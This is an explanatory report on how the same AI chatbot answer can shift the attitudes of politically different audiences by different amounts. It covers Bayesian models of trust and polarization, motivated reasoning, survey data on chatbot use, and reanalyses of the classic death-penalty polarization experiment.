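# How one AI answer affects the attitudes of different audiences

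## What it means for one answer to affect audiences differently

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude give people of every political leaning much the same answer to many questions. That answer may shift one group's opinions but not another's, shift both equally, or occasionally push them in opposite directions. Most of the vocabulary for describing these effects comes from political scientists and psychologists, who were studying them with newspaper articles and fact-checks long before chatbots existed.

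Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage causes job losses, and it replies that economists disagree, that many studies of modest increases find small job losses or none, and that large increases carry more risk. Two groups read this exact reply. Most people in one group favour a higher minimum wage, and most people in the other oppose it. Real chatbots vary their wording from user to user, so the example is simplified, but giving both groups the same text means that different wording can't explain any difference in how they respond.

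### Beliefs, attitudes and values

That answer could change a reader's beliefs, attitudes or values. A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a higher minimum wage would eliminate many jobs. An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as the minimum wage increase itself. A *value* is a broad and fairly stable priority, such as equality or tradition, that shapes many attitudes. Someone who values equality highly will probably have views on taxes, housing and schools that fit their view on wages.

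Beliefs about a policy's effects influence people's attitudes toward it but do not fully determine them. An opponent of the wage increase may read the chatbot's answer, accept that job losses would be smaller than he had thought, and still oppose the increase because he thinks the state should not set wages. A supporter may accept that some people would lose their jobs and still think higher pay for everyone else is worth it. A researcher would have to ask about both job losses and the policy to see that the answer corrected their beliefs without changing their attitudes.

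Facts can probably change attitudes more on some issues than on others. In a July and August 2026 survey of 1,036 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 76% said they rely more on facts than on their values when they think about the economy, and 21% said they rely more on values (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026). On abortion, 49% gave each answer. These percentages may be inaccurate, because people don't judge their own reasoning very well and "I rely on facts" is the more flattering answer. Those problems less easily explain the difference between the two issues.

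Most studies of persuasion, with or without AI, measure beliefs and attitudes. Values are harder to study, partly because they are broad, stable priorities that are unlikely to change much in one sitting. A change in one attitude is also weak evidence of a change in values. If the minimum wage answer had made readers care more about equality, it should also have caused lasting changes in some of their views on subjects it didn't cover. An experiment in which readers answer one question about wages a minute after finishing the text cannot detect those changes.

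People use these words more loosely in everyday speech. AP-NORC also asked whether political division in the United States comes more from Americans having different "beliefs about how to address major problems" or from their relying on different facts; 54% chose different beliefs and 43% chose different facts. This report calls such beliefs attitudes.

### Effects need a comparison

A *group effect* is the average change that an answer causes in one group, compared with what the group would have thought under some stated alternative. That alternative is the *baseline*:

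group effect = the group's average attitude with the answer − the same group's average attitude under the baseline

The second term is hard to measure because the same people cannot both read an answer and not read it. Researchers usually split each group at random, show the answer to one half and give the other half the baseline. With enough people, random assignment makes the halves alike in everything else, so the difference between their averages estimates the answer's effect on that group.

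Comparing people's attitudes before and after they use a chatbot can give the wrong estimate of its effect, because attitudes also change for other reasons. Suppose supporters of the minimum wage increase average 70 on a 100-point scale in March, use a chatbot for a month, and average 74 in April. If a large employer announced record profits in the meantime, and supporters who never used a chatbot went from 70 to 73, the chatbot's effect would be one point rather than four. The comparison can also miss an effect. If supporters who used the chatbot stayed at 70 while those who did not fell to 66, the comparison would show no change even though the chatbot had an effect of four points. People may also ask a chatbot about the minimum wage because they are already reconsidering their views, and they might have changed their minds anyway.

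Before-and-after figures have another weakness, which matters especially when comparing groups. A person's survey reply on any given day is partly noise. If a researcher sorts people into supporters and opponents by their first reply, the supporters will include some who replied unusually high that day and the opponents some who replied unusually low. When asked again, both groups tend to move back towards the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. This makes the groups appear to converge even if they read nothing in between, and a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that a chatbot brings people together.

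The measured effect also depends on the baseline, and no single baseline is correct. Common choices are no answer, a refusal to answer, and an ordinary encyclopedia entry on the same subject. If the chatbot's answer takes supporters from 70 to 74, and an encyclopedia entry covering the same studies would have taken them to 73, the chatbot's effect is four points compared with no answer and one point compared with the encyclopedia. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of reading about the subject, while the second is closer to what this chatbot adds to the sources people would otherwise have used. A claim that an AI "shifted opinion by four points" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

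### The average and the gap

Disagreement between groups is easy to confuse with a difference in how they respond to information. A *gap* is the difference between two groups' average attitudes, and it can be very large even if neither group responds to information in an unusual way. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a graph that has one line for each group. The vertical axis is support for a policy, and the horizontal axis runs from arguments against the policy, through no information, to arguments for it. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap, and the slope of each line is the effect of information on that group. If the lines are parallel, the same arguments move both groups by the same amount and the gap stays the same.

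This pattern, in which groups that disagree move in the same direction by about the same amount, is called *parallel updating*. Coppock argues that it is the normal case. Whether or not that is true, it is a common mistake to conclude that a text affected two groups differently because they still disagree after reading it. They already disagreed before reading it. Coppock suspects that the disagreement comes mainly from cues about what one's own group thinks and from differences in the information the groups have seen in the past.

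Suppose the two groups are the same size, and attitudes to a higher minimum wage are measured from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). Without the answer, the groups average 70 and 30, so the overall average is 50 and the gap between them is 40.

| Effect on supporters / opponents | Supporters | Opponents | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer (baseline) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
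| +4 / +4 | 74 | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| +4 / −4 | 74 | 26 | 50 | 48 |
| −4 / +4 | 66 | 34 | 50 | 32 |
| +6 / +2 | 76 | 32 | 54 | 44 |

When the two groups are the same size, the overall average changes by half the sum of the two effects, and the gap changes by the effect on supporters minus the effect on opponents. One can therefore change without the other. If both groups move 4 points towards the policy, the average rises by 4 points and the gap stays the same. If supporters move 4 points towards the policy and opponents move 4 points away, the average stays the same and the gap widens by 8 points. If those directions are reversed, the average still stays the same, but the gap narrows by 8 points. A company that tracked only the average opinion of its users would miss both of these changes in the gap.

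In the last row, both groups move towards the policy, but by different amounts, so the gap grows by 4 points even though neither group moves away from it. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove a backfire effect, in which an argument moves people away from the position it supports. Researchers need to measure the effect on each group separately to tell whether one has occurred. The figures alone don't establish which row is desirable. The +4/+4 answer moves both groups equally but still wins support for one side, so whether it is neutral depends on whether neutrality refers to the speaker's aim, the treatment of the views or the effect on readers.

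A group effect is an average, so an effect of zero is compatible with half the group moving up 8 points and the other half moving down 8. The scale can also create differences between groups. On a 100-point scale, a group that already averages 97 can rise by only 3 points on average, however persuasive it finds the answer, while a group that averages 50 can rise by up to 50. Coppock points out that measured effects can differ between groups even when the effects on the underlying attitudes are equal. When one group starts near the end of the scale, a modest difference between two groups' effects may therefore come from how the questionnaire measures attitudes.

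### How many people ask AI about politics

How much these differences matter outside an experiment depends on how many people read AI answers and who those people are. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, about half of them daily. Some 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), based on a US survey in April, reports a higher figure for a broader question, with 60% having used any kind of AI to look up the answer to a question.

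Chatbot users are politically mixed. In the Pew data, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean towards either party. Use varies far more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. It also varies by income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. So an answer about the minimum wage will reach many supporters and opponents of the policy, but it will reach a larger share of the young and the well-off than of the old and the poor.

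Figures for political use are much less settled. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by a Princeton University research group, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information at 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The lower figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). In that survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. The upper figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations.

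A single poll can produce most of the fivefold range that appears to be a contradiction between pollsters. In August 2026 Pew asked adults how often they get news from chatbots. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 3% said often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots is therefore 3%, 15% or 35%, depending on whether one counts only "often", adds "sometimes", or also adds "rarely". Gallup's figures from May are similar. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that 7% of adults relied on AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and 57% did not use them for news at all, which leaves roughly a third who use them a little.

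The form of the question affects the results even within one organisation's surveys. Pew's February survey asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots to get news, yes or no, and 13% of all adults said yes. The August survey offered "rarely" as an answer, and 35% chose that or a more frequent option. Growth in use cannot explain much of the difference, because 25% had already chosen one of those answers to the same question in 2025. Many people who occasionally get news from a chatbot apparently do not count themselves as doing so unless "rarely" is an option.

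The share of people who report using chatbots also depends on the subject and period a poll asks about. Asking whether people ever use them for politics covers far more than asking about one election this autumn. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The remaining 44% or so is slightly above the top of the Princeton group's range, but the question covered a broad topic and counted any use, however rare. Some polls ask about plans instead. In a May survey by the firm Change Research, 15% of voters expected to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). AP-NORC asked a stricter question, where people go first to check whether news about the midterms is true, and 4% named a chatbot.

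The low figures probably understate how many people get AI answers that could affect their political attitudes, because they count only people who think of themselves as asking about an election or following the news. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment may be writing an essay or worrying about her own café. She may well not report this as political use, even though the answer bears on a political attitude. People who ask such questions are among the 42% of adults who search for information with chatbots, but no survey counts them separately.

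Polls about chatbot use leave out a larger group, the people who see AI answers in search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they do. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check midterm news, 37% said an internet search, about nine times as many as said a chatbot. Many of them will have seen an AI answer they didn't ask for.

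## Why readers with different beliefs update differently on the same evidence

Two people can read the same answer, reason about it equally well and still change their minds by different amounts. In some situations they ought to move in opposite directions. Identifying those situations requires a standard for how far evidence should move someone, and the usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Psychologists and philosophers mostly use it as a benchmark, and few of them think people do the calculation in their heads.

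### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 75% likely gives it odds of 3 to 1, because 75 is three times 25. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose three readers start with different beliefs about whether a modest rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs. A chatbot's answer describes a study that found small job losses, and all three agree that such a finding is three times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

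| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | +15 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | +25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | about 96% | about +6 |

The readers all follow the same rule, and each one's odds triple. But the gap between the first two widens from 40 points to 50, while the gap between the first and the third narrows from 80 to about 71. The differences in the last column come entirely from where the readers started, so they aren't evidence that the undecided reader is open-minded or that the 90% reader is stubborn. Coppock's warning about attitude scales also applies to probabilities, since equal responses to evidence can look unequal when measured in points.

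The starting belief affects the size of the change but not its direction. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises everyone's belief, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Two Bayesian readers can move in opposite directions only if they have different likelihood ratios, meaning they disagree about what the evidence indicates.

### Trust in the source

The most familiar reason two readers update differently on the same evidence is that one trusts the source and the other doesn't. Suppose a source is either reliable or inverted. A reliable source asserts a true claim 80% of the time and a false claim 20% of the time, and an inverted source does the reverse.

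Suppose a reliable chatbot has a 0.8 chance of asserting a claim about wages if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, and an unreliable chatbot has the reverse. Two readers who are each 50% sure of the claim see a chatbot assert it. The first is 90% sure that the chatbot is reliable, so for her the chance of seeing the assertion is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, which raises her belief to 74%. The second is only 30% sure that the chatbot is reliable, so for him the two chances are 0.38 and 0.62. His ratio is about 0.6, which lowers his belief to 38%. The readers agree about how each kind of chatbot behaves and update differently only because they disagree about which kind this one is.

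An inverted source is unusual because it is wrong more often than it is right, so a listener does better to believe the opposite of what it asserts. Some readers may see a chatbot this way on certain political questions, but a more common suspicion is that it would give the same answer whatever the facts were. Suppose the alternative to a reliable source is one that always asserts the claim. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the source is reliable then has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94 chance of seeing the claim if it is true and a 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 chance if it is false. The ratio is still above 1, so his belief in the claim rises slightly, to 55%.

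| Probability that the source is reliable | Belief after, if the alternative is inverted | Belief after, if the alternative always asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 38% | 55% |
| 10% | 26% | 52% |

In the right-hand column, distrust shrinks the update towards zero but cannot reverse it. So whether a distrusted answer backfires depends on what the reader thinks the chatbot would have said if the claim were false. A survey question such as "How much do you trust this chatbot?" doesn't measure that, so a researcher would have to ask about it separately.

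*The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by the philosophers Henderson and Gebharter, studies a similar model in which an unreliable source answers at random. In this model too, a single report moves everyone in the same direction, by an amount that depends on their trust in the source. But two conflicting reports can polarize people. In the paper's example, Alice initially thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true, and Bob thinks it is 25% likely. One source supports the claim and a second opposes it. Alice thinks the first source is 60% likely to be reliable and the second 40%, while Bob thinks the reverse. An unreliable source supports the claim 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. After both reports, Alice thinks the claim is about 87% likely, and Bob thinks it is about 20% likely.

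If Alice and Bob swap their starting beliefs and keep their views of the sources, the same two reports bring them closer together, to about 43% and 70%. Whether people polarize in this model therefore depends on whether the believers are the ones who trust the supporting source. In politics they often are, since people who disagree about a subject such as climate change also tend to trust different news outlets. A chatbot that answers the wage question by citing one study from a trade union and one from an employers' association may create the same conditions, even if every reader trusts the chatbot to report both studies correctly.

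Readers also adjust their trust in a source based on what it asserts, so disagreement on one subject can lead to disagreement on another. Suppose two readers are both 70% sure that a chatbot is reliable rather than inverted, meaning that it tends to assert the opposite of the truth. One thinks a claim about wages is 90% likely to be true, and the other thinks it is 10% likely. When the chatbot asserts the claim, both raise their belief in it, to about 94% and 15%. The first reader's trust in the chatbot rises to 87% because the answer matched what she already thought, while the second reader's trust falls to 45%.

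Now both readers ask about rent control. Each is 50% confident that it reduces house building, and the chatbot asserts that it does. The first reader's confidence rises to 72% and the second's falls to 47%. Their views on wages and housing have become linked, although neither subject bears on the other. An experiment with one answer on one subject would not have revealed this link, because it would have shown both people moving the same way.

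### Which background beliefs allow opposite updates

Trust is one example of a background belief that changes what evidence means. Belief polarization occurs when people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and each become more confident. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this response can be rational and identifies the background beliefs that make it possible. Psychologists had long treated it as an error, and two of them wrote in 1982 that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

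In one of their examples, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

For their general result, Jern and colleagues assume that two people agree on how a situation works, including the probability of each effect given its causes. The two may disagree only about the starting facts, which are those that nothing else in the model explains. A Bayesian network represents the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If every route from a starting fact to the evidence passes through the hypothesis, the two people cannot update in opposite directions. They may, but need not, do so if some route bypasses the hypothesis.

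Suppose a disease affects a test result, and smoking makes the disease more likely. Two doctors who disagree about whether the patient smokes may also disagree about how likely the disease is. But smoking affects the test only through the disease, so they must agree about what a positive result indicates, and they will update in the same direction. Now suppose the patient's blood sugar also affects the test directly. A high reading may then point to one disease if blood sugar is low and to another if it is high, so doctors who disagree about blood sugar can draw opposite conclusions. A source's reliability works like blood sugar, because it affects what the source asserts but not whether the claim is true.

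The same condition applies to people who move towards each other from both sides. It had been common to think that meeting in the middle could be rational and that moving apart could not. In this analysis, any structure that allows one of them allows the other. (A gap can still narrow when everyone moves the same way, as it did between the 10% and 90% readers.)

In their most useful example for thinking about balanced answers, which doesn't involve trust, a patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to the "allozedic" class and Y1 and Y2 to the "hypozedic" class, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10%. The doctors run it twice, and it indicates L1 once and Y1 once.

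| Disease | Chance of these two results | Dr A before | Dr A after | Dr B before | Dr B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.07 | 5% | 9.5% | 40% | 75.7% |
| L2 | 0.01 | 30% | 8.1% | 25% | 6.8% |
| Y2 | 0.01 | 25% | 6.8% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Y1 | 0.07 | 40% | 75.7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| **Allozedic (L1 or L2)** | | **35%** | **17.6%** | **65%** | **82.4%** |

The two results can't both be right. Dr A initially thought Y1 much more likely than L1, so she treats the L1 result as the probable error, and Dr B does the opposite. Each becomes more confident in the class they already favoured. Both have read the same results, agree on the test's accuracy, and have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

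The disease example can be adapted to a minimum wage rise. The four diseases become four possible effects, from almost no job losses to very large ones, and the two test results become two studies. A reader who thinks very large losses are far-fetched will treat the study that found them as a fluke, while a reader with the opposite view will discard the other study. On this account, a chatbot that carefully reports one study on each side could leave both readers more certain of their opposing views on whether the policy causes large job losses. Jern and colleagues used the same structure to reinterpret the best-known polarization experiment, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed people two conflicting studies of the death penalty.

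In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the structures that permit opposite updates made people diverge in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. That is often enough to matter, but nobody knows whether real political questions resemble random draws. Another problem is that, with enough freedom to invent background beliefs, one can make many reactions look rational after the fact. Jern and colleagues offer their reinterpretations only as possibilities that the older experiments had not ruled out.

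The researchers also ran the medical task as an experiment with 417 people, giving them the disease frequencies so that the relevant beliefs would be known. Among participants first asked to choose which result was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain when Bayes' rule implied they should, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results named only the two classes. Without that prompt, the most common response, at 40%, was to become *less* certain. People leaned in the direction the theory predicts, but many responded differently.

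*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 314 Americans and measured how far people's beliefs moved as well as in which direction. Again, more people became more certain when they should have, 45% compared with 31% in the control group. But the average change in certainty was about the same in both groups, because people readily became less sure when the evidence called for it and were reluctant to become more sure. A model of someone who can keep only two hypotheses in mind at once fitted their answers better than the full Bayesian model. At least in this task, limited attention made people polarize less than perfect reasoners would have.

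### Whether readers can predict their own drift

A Bayesian can know that people respond differently to evidence and still expect no change, on average, in her own belief. Suppose she is 50% confident in the wage claim and is about to look up a study. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the study will report small losses if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. She therefore expects that finding with probability 40%, and it would raise her confidence to 75%. If the study reports something else, which has probability 60%, her confidence would fall to about 33%. Her expected confidence after reading the study is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% ≈ 50%, the same as before.

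A Bayesian who knows what she might observe and updates on what she does observe always expects her belief tomorrow to match, on average, her belief today. If she expected to be at 60% tomorrow on average, she would already have reason to be at 60% today. Other people may still be able to predict how her belief will change. For example, a company that knows what its chatbot says about wages can forecast which way its users' beliefs will move, because it has information that they lack.

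*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) points out that people often predict how their own opinions will drift. Dorst, a philosopher, expected a book by Thomas Piketty to make him less optimistic about the economic system and one by Steven Pinker to make him more optimistic, and he read both. A student who leaves for a liberal university in a liberal city can guess that her politics will become more liberal. The models of source trust and background belief described so far are all standard Bayesian models, and this kind of predictable drift can't be rational under those models. Dorst thinks it can be rational, and that the standard models wrongly assume a rational person always knows how she should respond to her evidence. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when she doesn't know how she should respond to it.

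His main example is a word puzzle. Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, she will see a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, that can be completed into an English word. If it landed tails, she will see a string that can't. She has seven seconds to look for a word. If she finds one, she can be certain the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one.

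Suppose someone is 50% confident that a word fits a string of letters, and she finds half of the words that exist. On the standard account, she learns only whether she found one. A quarter of the time she finds a word and becomes 100% confident, and three quarters of the time she doesn't and drops to one third, so her average confidence stays at 50%. In Dorst's model, she is also sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, though she can't be sure whether it does. If there is a word and she fails to find it, she should rationally raise her confidence to two thirds.

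| What happens | Probability | Standard account | Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average belief in heads** | | **50%** | **about 58%** |

Haley ends up closer to the truth than her initial 50% in every row of the last column, which is why Dorst calls the update rational. She moves further when there is a word than when there isn't, so her average belief in heads rises, and she can know all this beforehand.

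Dorst tested the idea by giving one group puzzles that had a solution when a coin landed heads and another group puzzles that had a solution when it landed tails. After four puzzles each, the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7% and the second's was 36.3%. Two more groups drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes equally weak but easy to interpret. These groups diverged much less, which makes it harder to attribute the puzzle result to people underreacting to weak evidence.

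A rise from 50% to 58% is modest, but such rises can add up. Over many independent coins and puzzles, Haley's average confidence in heads will settle near 58%, so she will become almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads. She started at 50% on that claim and could have predicted the whole change. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim and expects to become nearly certain of it must also expect that certainty to be misplaced almost half the time, so Dorst's argument needs a weaker standard of rationality. He requires only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the question she cares about, and he lets her forget the letter strings along the way. Each step meets this standard, though she would reject the full sequence if someone offered it to her at the start. Dorst admits that a reader "might understandably get off the boat here".

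People often look harder for flaws in studies that contradict their beliefs. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended this as a sensible use of limited time, but he thought it could justify polarization only in people who didn't realize they were doing it. Someone who knows that she examined only one side should expect to find flaws only on that side. Dorst replies that searching for flaws is like searching for words, in that finding one is clear evidence but finding none is ambiguous. If Dorst is right, two readers of a balanced chatbot answer might each look for flaws in the half they disagree with, know that they are doing so, and still end up further apart in their beliefs.

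The main published objection, made in the LessWrong forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, is that the ambiguity comes from an incomplete description of what Haley observes. The post argues that she must have either noticed that the string looks like a word or not. Once she has a probability for every combination of what she might notice and whether a word exists, Bayes' rule determines her response and the predictable rise disappears. The post accepts that real people can't keep track of so many probabilities and may well drift for this reason, but it counts the drift as a failure of rationality.

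This objection has some force. In the model, when Haley finds nothing, her rational belief is two thirds if there is a word and one third if there isn't. If she could see that her belief was two thirds and knew that she had responded rationally, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst replies that she may know her belief but can't be sure it is the rational one. The dispute is therefore about whether an ideally rational person can doubt her own rationality. Another philosopher, Bernhard Salow, reasons in the opposite direction and denies that ambiguous evidence exists because it would permit predictable drift.

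A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that Haley would lose money, but she has no reason to accept the proposed trade. Using the 58% figure, a buyer would pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 42 cents for a promise to deliver, after the puzzle, a ticket that pays $1 on tails. The 42 cents is what she expects to think the tails ticket worth by then. The buyer would pay 92 cents in total and be certain to collect a dollar. Haley considers the coin fair now, so the tails ticket is currently worth 50 cents to her, whatever she expects to think it worth later. She would, however, lose about 8 cents a round on average if she had promised to sell tails tickets at whatever price matched her belief after each puzzle. Dorst's conditions protect her when the options are fixed in advance, but not when the price depends on her belief.

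Whether this updating is rational matters less for predicting what an audience will do, because both sides accept that when evidence is hard to assess, people may drift in a direction they could have foreseen.

### Motivated reasoning

All of these explanations assume that readers are trying to get the answer right. The rival explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people distort the evidence towards conclusions they would like to be true. One simple way to write it is to add a term to Bayes' rule:

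odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before × pull of the preferred conclusion

Two readers both start at 50% on the wage claim and accept a likelihood ratio of 3. The first has no stake in the claim and rises to 75%. The second has campaigned against the policy for years and would hate the claim to be true, which multiplies his odds by a quarter. His odds become 1 × 3 × ¼, or 3 to 4, so he falls to 43%. To an observer, he looks much like the reader who fell to 38% because he distrusted the source.

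Asking people how much they trust a source may not reveal whether trust or motive explains how they update, because the motive may itself shape the trust. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) models this possibility. Someone who wants to think well of a politician, and reads a newspaper report that he has performed badly, can keep her good opinion of him by deciding that the newspaper is biased. Her opinions of the politician and the newspaper are then consistent, so a researcher who measured both afterwards would not detect the motive's effect.

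If opponents of a policy reject a chatbot's answer because they doubt its sources, citing a source they trust should help. But if they dislike the conclusion, they will probably find a reason to doubt that source too.

### What data could tell the explanations apart

All of these accounts allow for the divergence, so the divergence alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. An experiment has to fix or measure the factors on which they differ before people see the answer.

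Some patterns would rule out the Bayesian accounts. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. To test for this pattern among chatbot users, a researcher could randomly give opponents of the minimum wage an answer reporting either small or large job losses, and compare both groups with people who saw neither answer. If both answers made opponents more confident that losses are large, and those were the only answers they had thought possible, no prior beliefs could justify the change.

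*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports a more sensitive test. Participants first gave their median guess about a politically charged fact, meaning a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the guess was too high, or that it was too low, and judged whether its source was truthful. Because they considered both messages equally likely to be true, a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source's honesty from either one. This is the earlier arithmetic of trust, in which an assertion leaves trust unchanged when the reader's belief in it is exactly 50%. Any tendency to rate the source as more truthful when its message is politically welcome must therefore come from something other than Bayesian updating. Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender,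 climate change and gun laws.

A less exact method is to measure people's beliefs beforehand, calculate how Bayes' rule would change them, and compare the result with the beliefs people end up with. *Bayesian or biased?* did this with political beliefs, partly to test the popular idea that clever people are better at talking themselves into what they want to believe. It measured analytic thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on the puzzles ended up closer to the Bayesian benchmark, and there was little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias. This counts against one version of motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence mainly to defend their side, but it doesn't show that motives have no effect.

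Gelpí and colleagues varied the motive directly and held the evidence fixed in a second experiment with 1,206 Americans. The task was of the same kind, but the stories described a problem in the participant's home state, such as acid lakes or a crop pest. For half of the participants, one of the two possible causes would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. This group reported that the problem affected them more, but the tax had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs after seeing the test results. Models that included motivated reasoning also fitted the data worse than the model without it. In an exploratory analysis, people in this group who thought the problem especially relevant to them moved towards the conclusion that would raise their taxes. Before seeing the test results, liberals and moderates were more inclined than conservatives to blame human activity for the acid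 lakes, whichever cause the figures they had been shown favoured.

These results conflict with Thaler's less than they may seem to. A tax increase in an invented scenario is a weaker motive than years of loyalty to a party, and Thaler measured judgments about a source, while Gelpí and colleagues measured beliefs about a cause. Motivated reasoning probably affects whom people believe on heated political subjects. It is much less clear how much it adds to ordinary differences in prior belief and trust when people read a chatbot's answer, and an experiment that records only attitudes before and after the answer can't measure this.

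## What experiments found about polarization and backfire

Readers with opposing beliefs can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and this is sometimes rational. The best-known experiment on this, which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, seemed to show that it happens readily. Later experiments with more people and better comparisons have mostly found that it doesn't, but they don't settle how much the response differs between groups.

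### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side had the better evidence overall.

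The students first saw a card with a study's result, and then a longer description that included criticisms of the study's method. At both stages they rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in its deterrent effect had changed. They also judged how convincing each study was.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the results. Supporters found the pro-deterrence study more convincing by 3.2 points, and opponents found the other study more convincing by 2.2 points. By the end, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favourable. Their reported beliefs about deterrence moved apart in the same way.

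After seeing only the result cards, however, both groups reported moving toward whichever result they had just read. The pro-deterrence result moved supporters up 1.3 points and opponents up 0.4, while the opposite result moved supporters down 0.7 and opponents down 0.9. The groups diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, when opponents reported that even the pro-deterrence study had made them more opposed.

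All of these figures are people's own reports of how much their attitudes changed. To answer, a student has to compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking before the experiment. She may instead say which side she thinks came out ahead. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty would choose 2 on a 7-point scale both before and after reading. A researcher who measured her attitude both times would record no change, but if he asked her how much it had changed, she might answer "more opposed" because the reading had reminded her why she objects.

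Several researchers later reran the experiment and measured attitudes twice, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of them found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, who ran one of these studies, are more cautious. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), they describe genuine polarization as real but infrequent. They don't count people who started out neutral and took up a moderate position, since these people may only have been working out what they thought.

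### The same experiment with a baseline

The 1979 design has another problem, which measuring attitudes twice doesn't fix. Every student read one study on each side, so there was no baseline group to compare them with, and nobody can tell what effect the evidence itself had.

Guess and Coppock recruited 686 people online and randomly assigned them to different pairs of studies. Some pairs supported deterrence, some contradicted it, and others were mixed or found no clear effect. The 118 people who read one study on each side repeated the Stanford students' task and reported similar changes in their views. Supporters reported becoming 2.6 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points less. The earlier result can therefore be repeated when researchers ask people to report how their own views changed.

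Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a different result. On a 7-point scale, each study that contradicted deterrence lowered support for the death penalty by 0.33 points among supporters and 0.04 among opponents. Each study that found deterrence raised support by 0.02 points among supporters and 0.07 among opponents. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two studies that contradicted deterrence with two that found it would increase support in both groups, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

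This is good evidence against the 1979 conclusion, but much weaker evidence that the two groups respond equally. Supporters' estimated shift (0.33) is three times as large as opponents', and only the supporters' shift is statistically distinguishable from zero.

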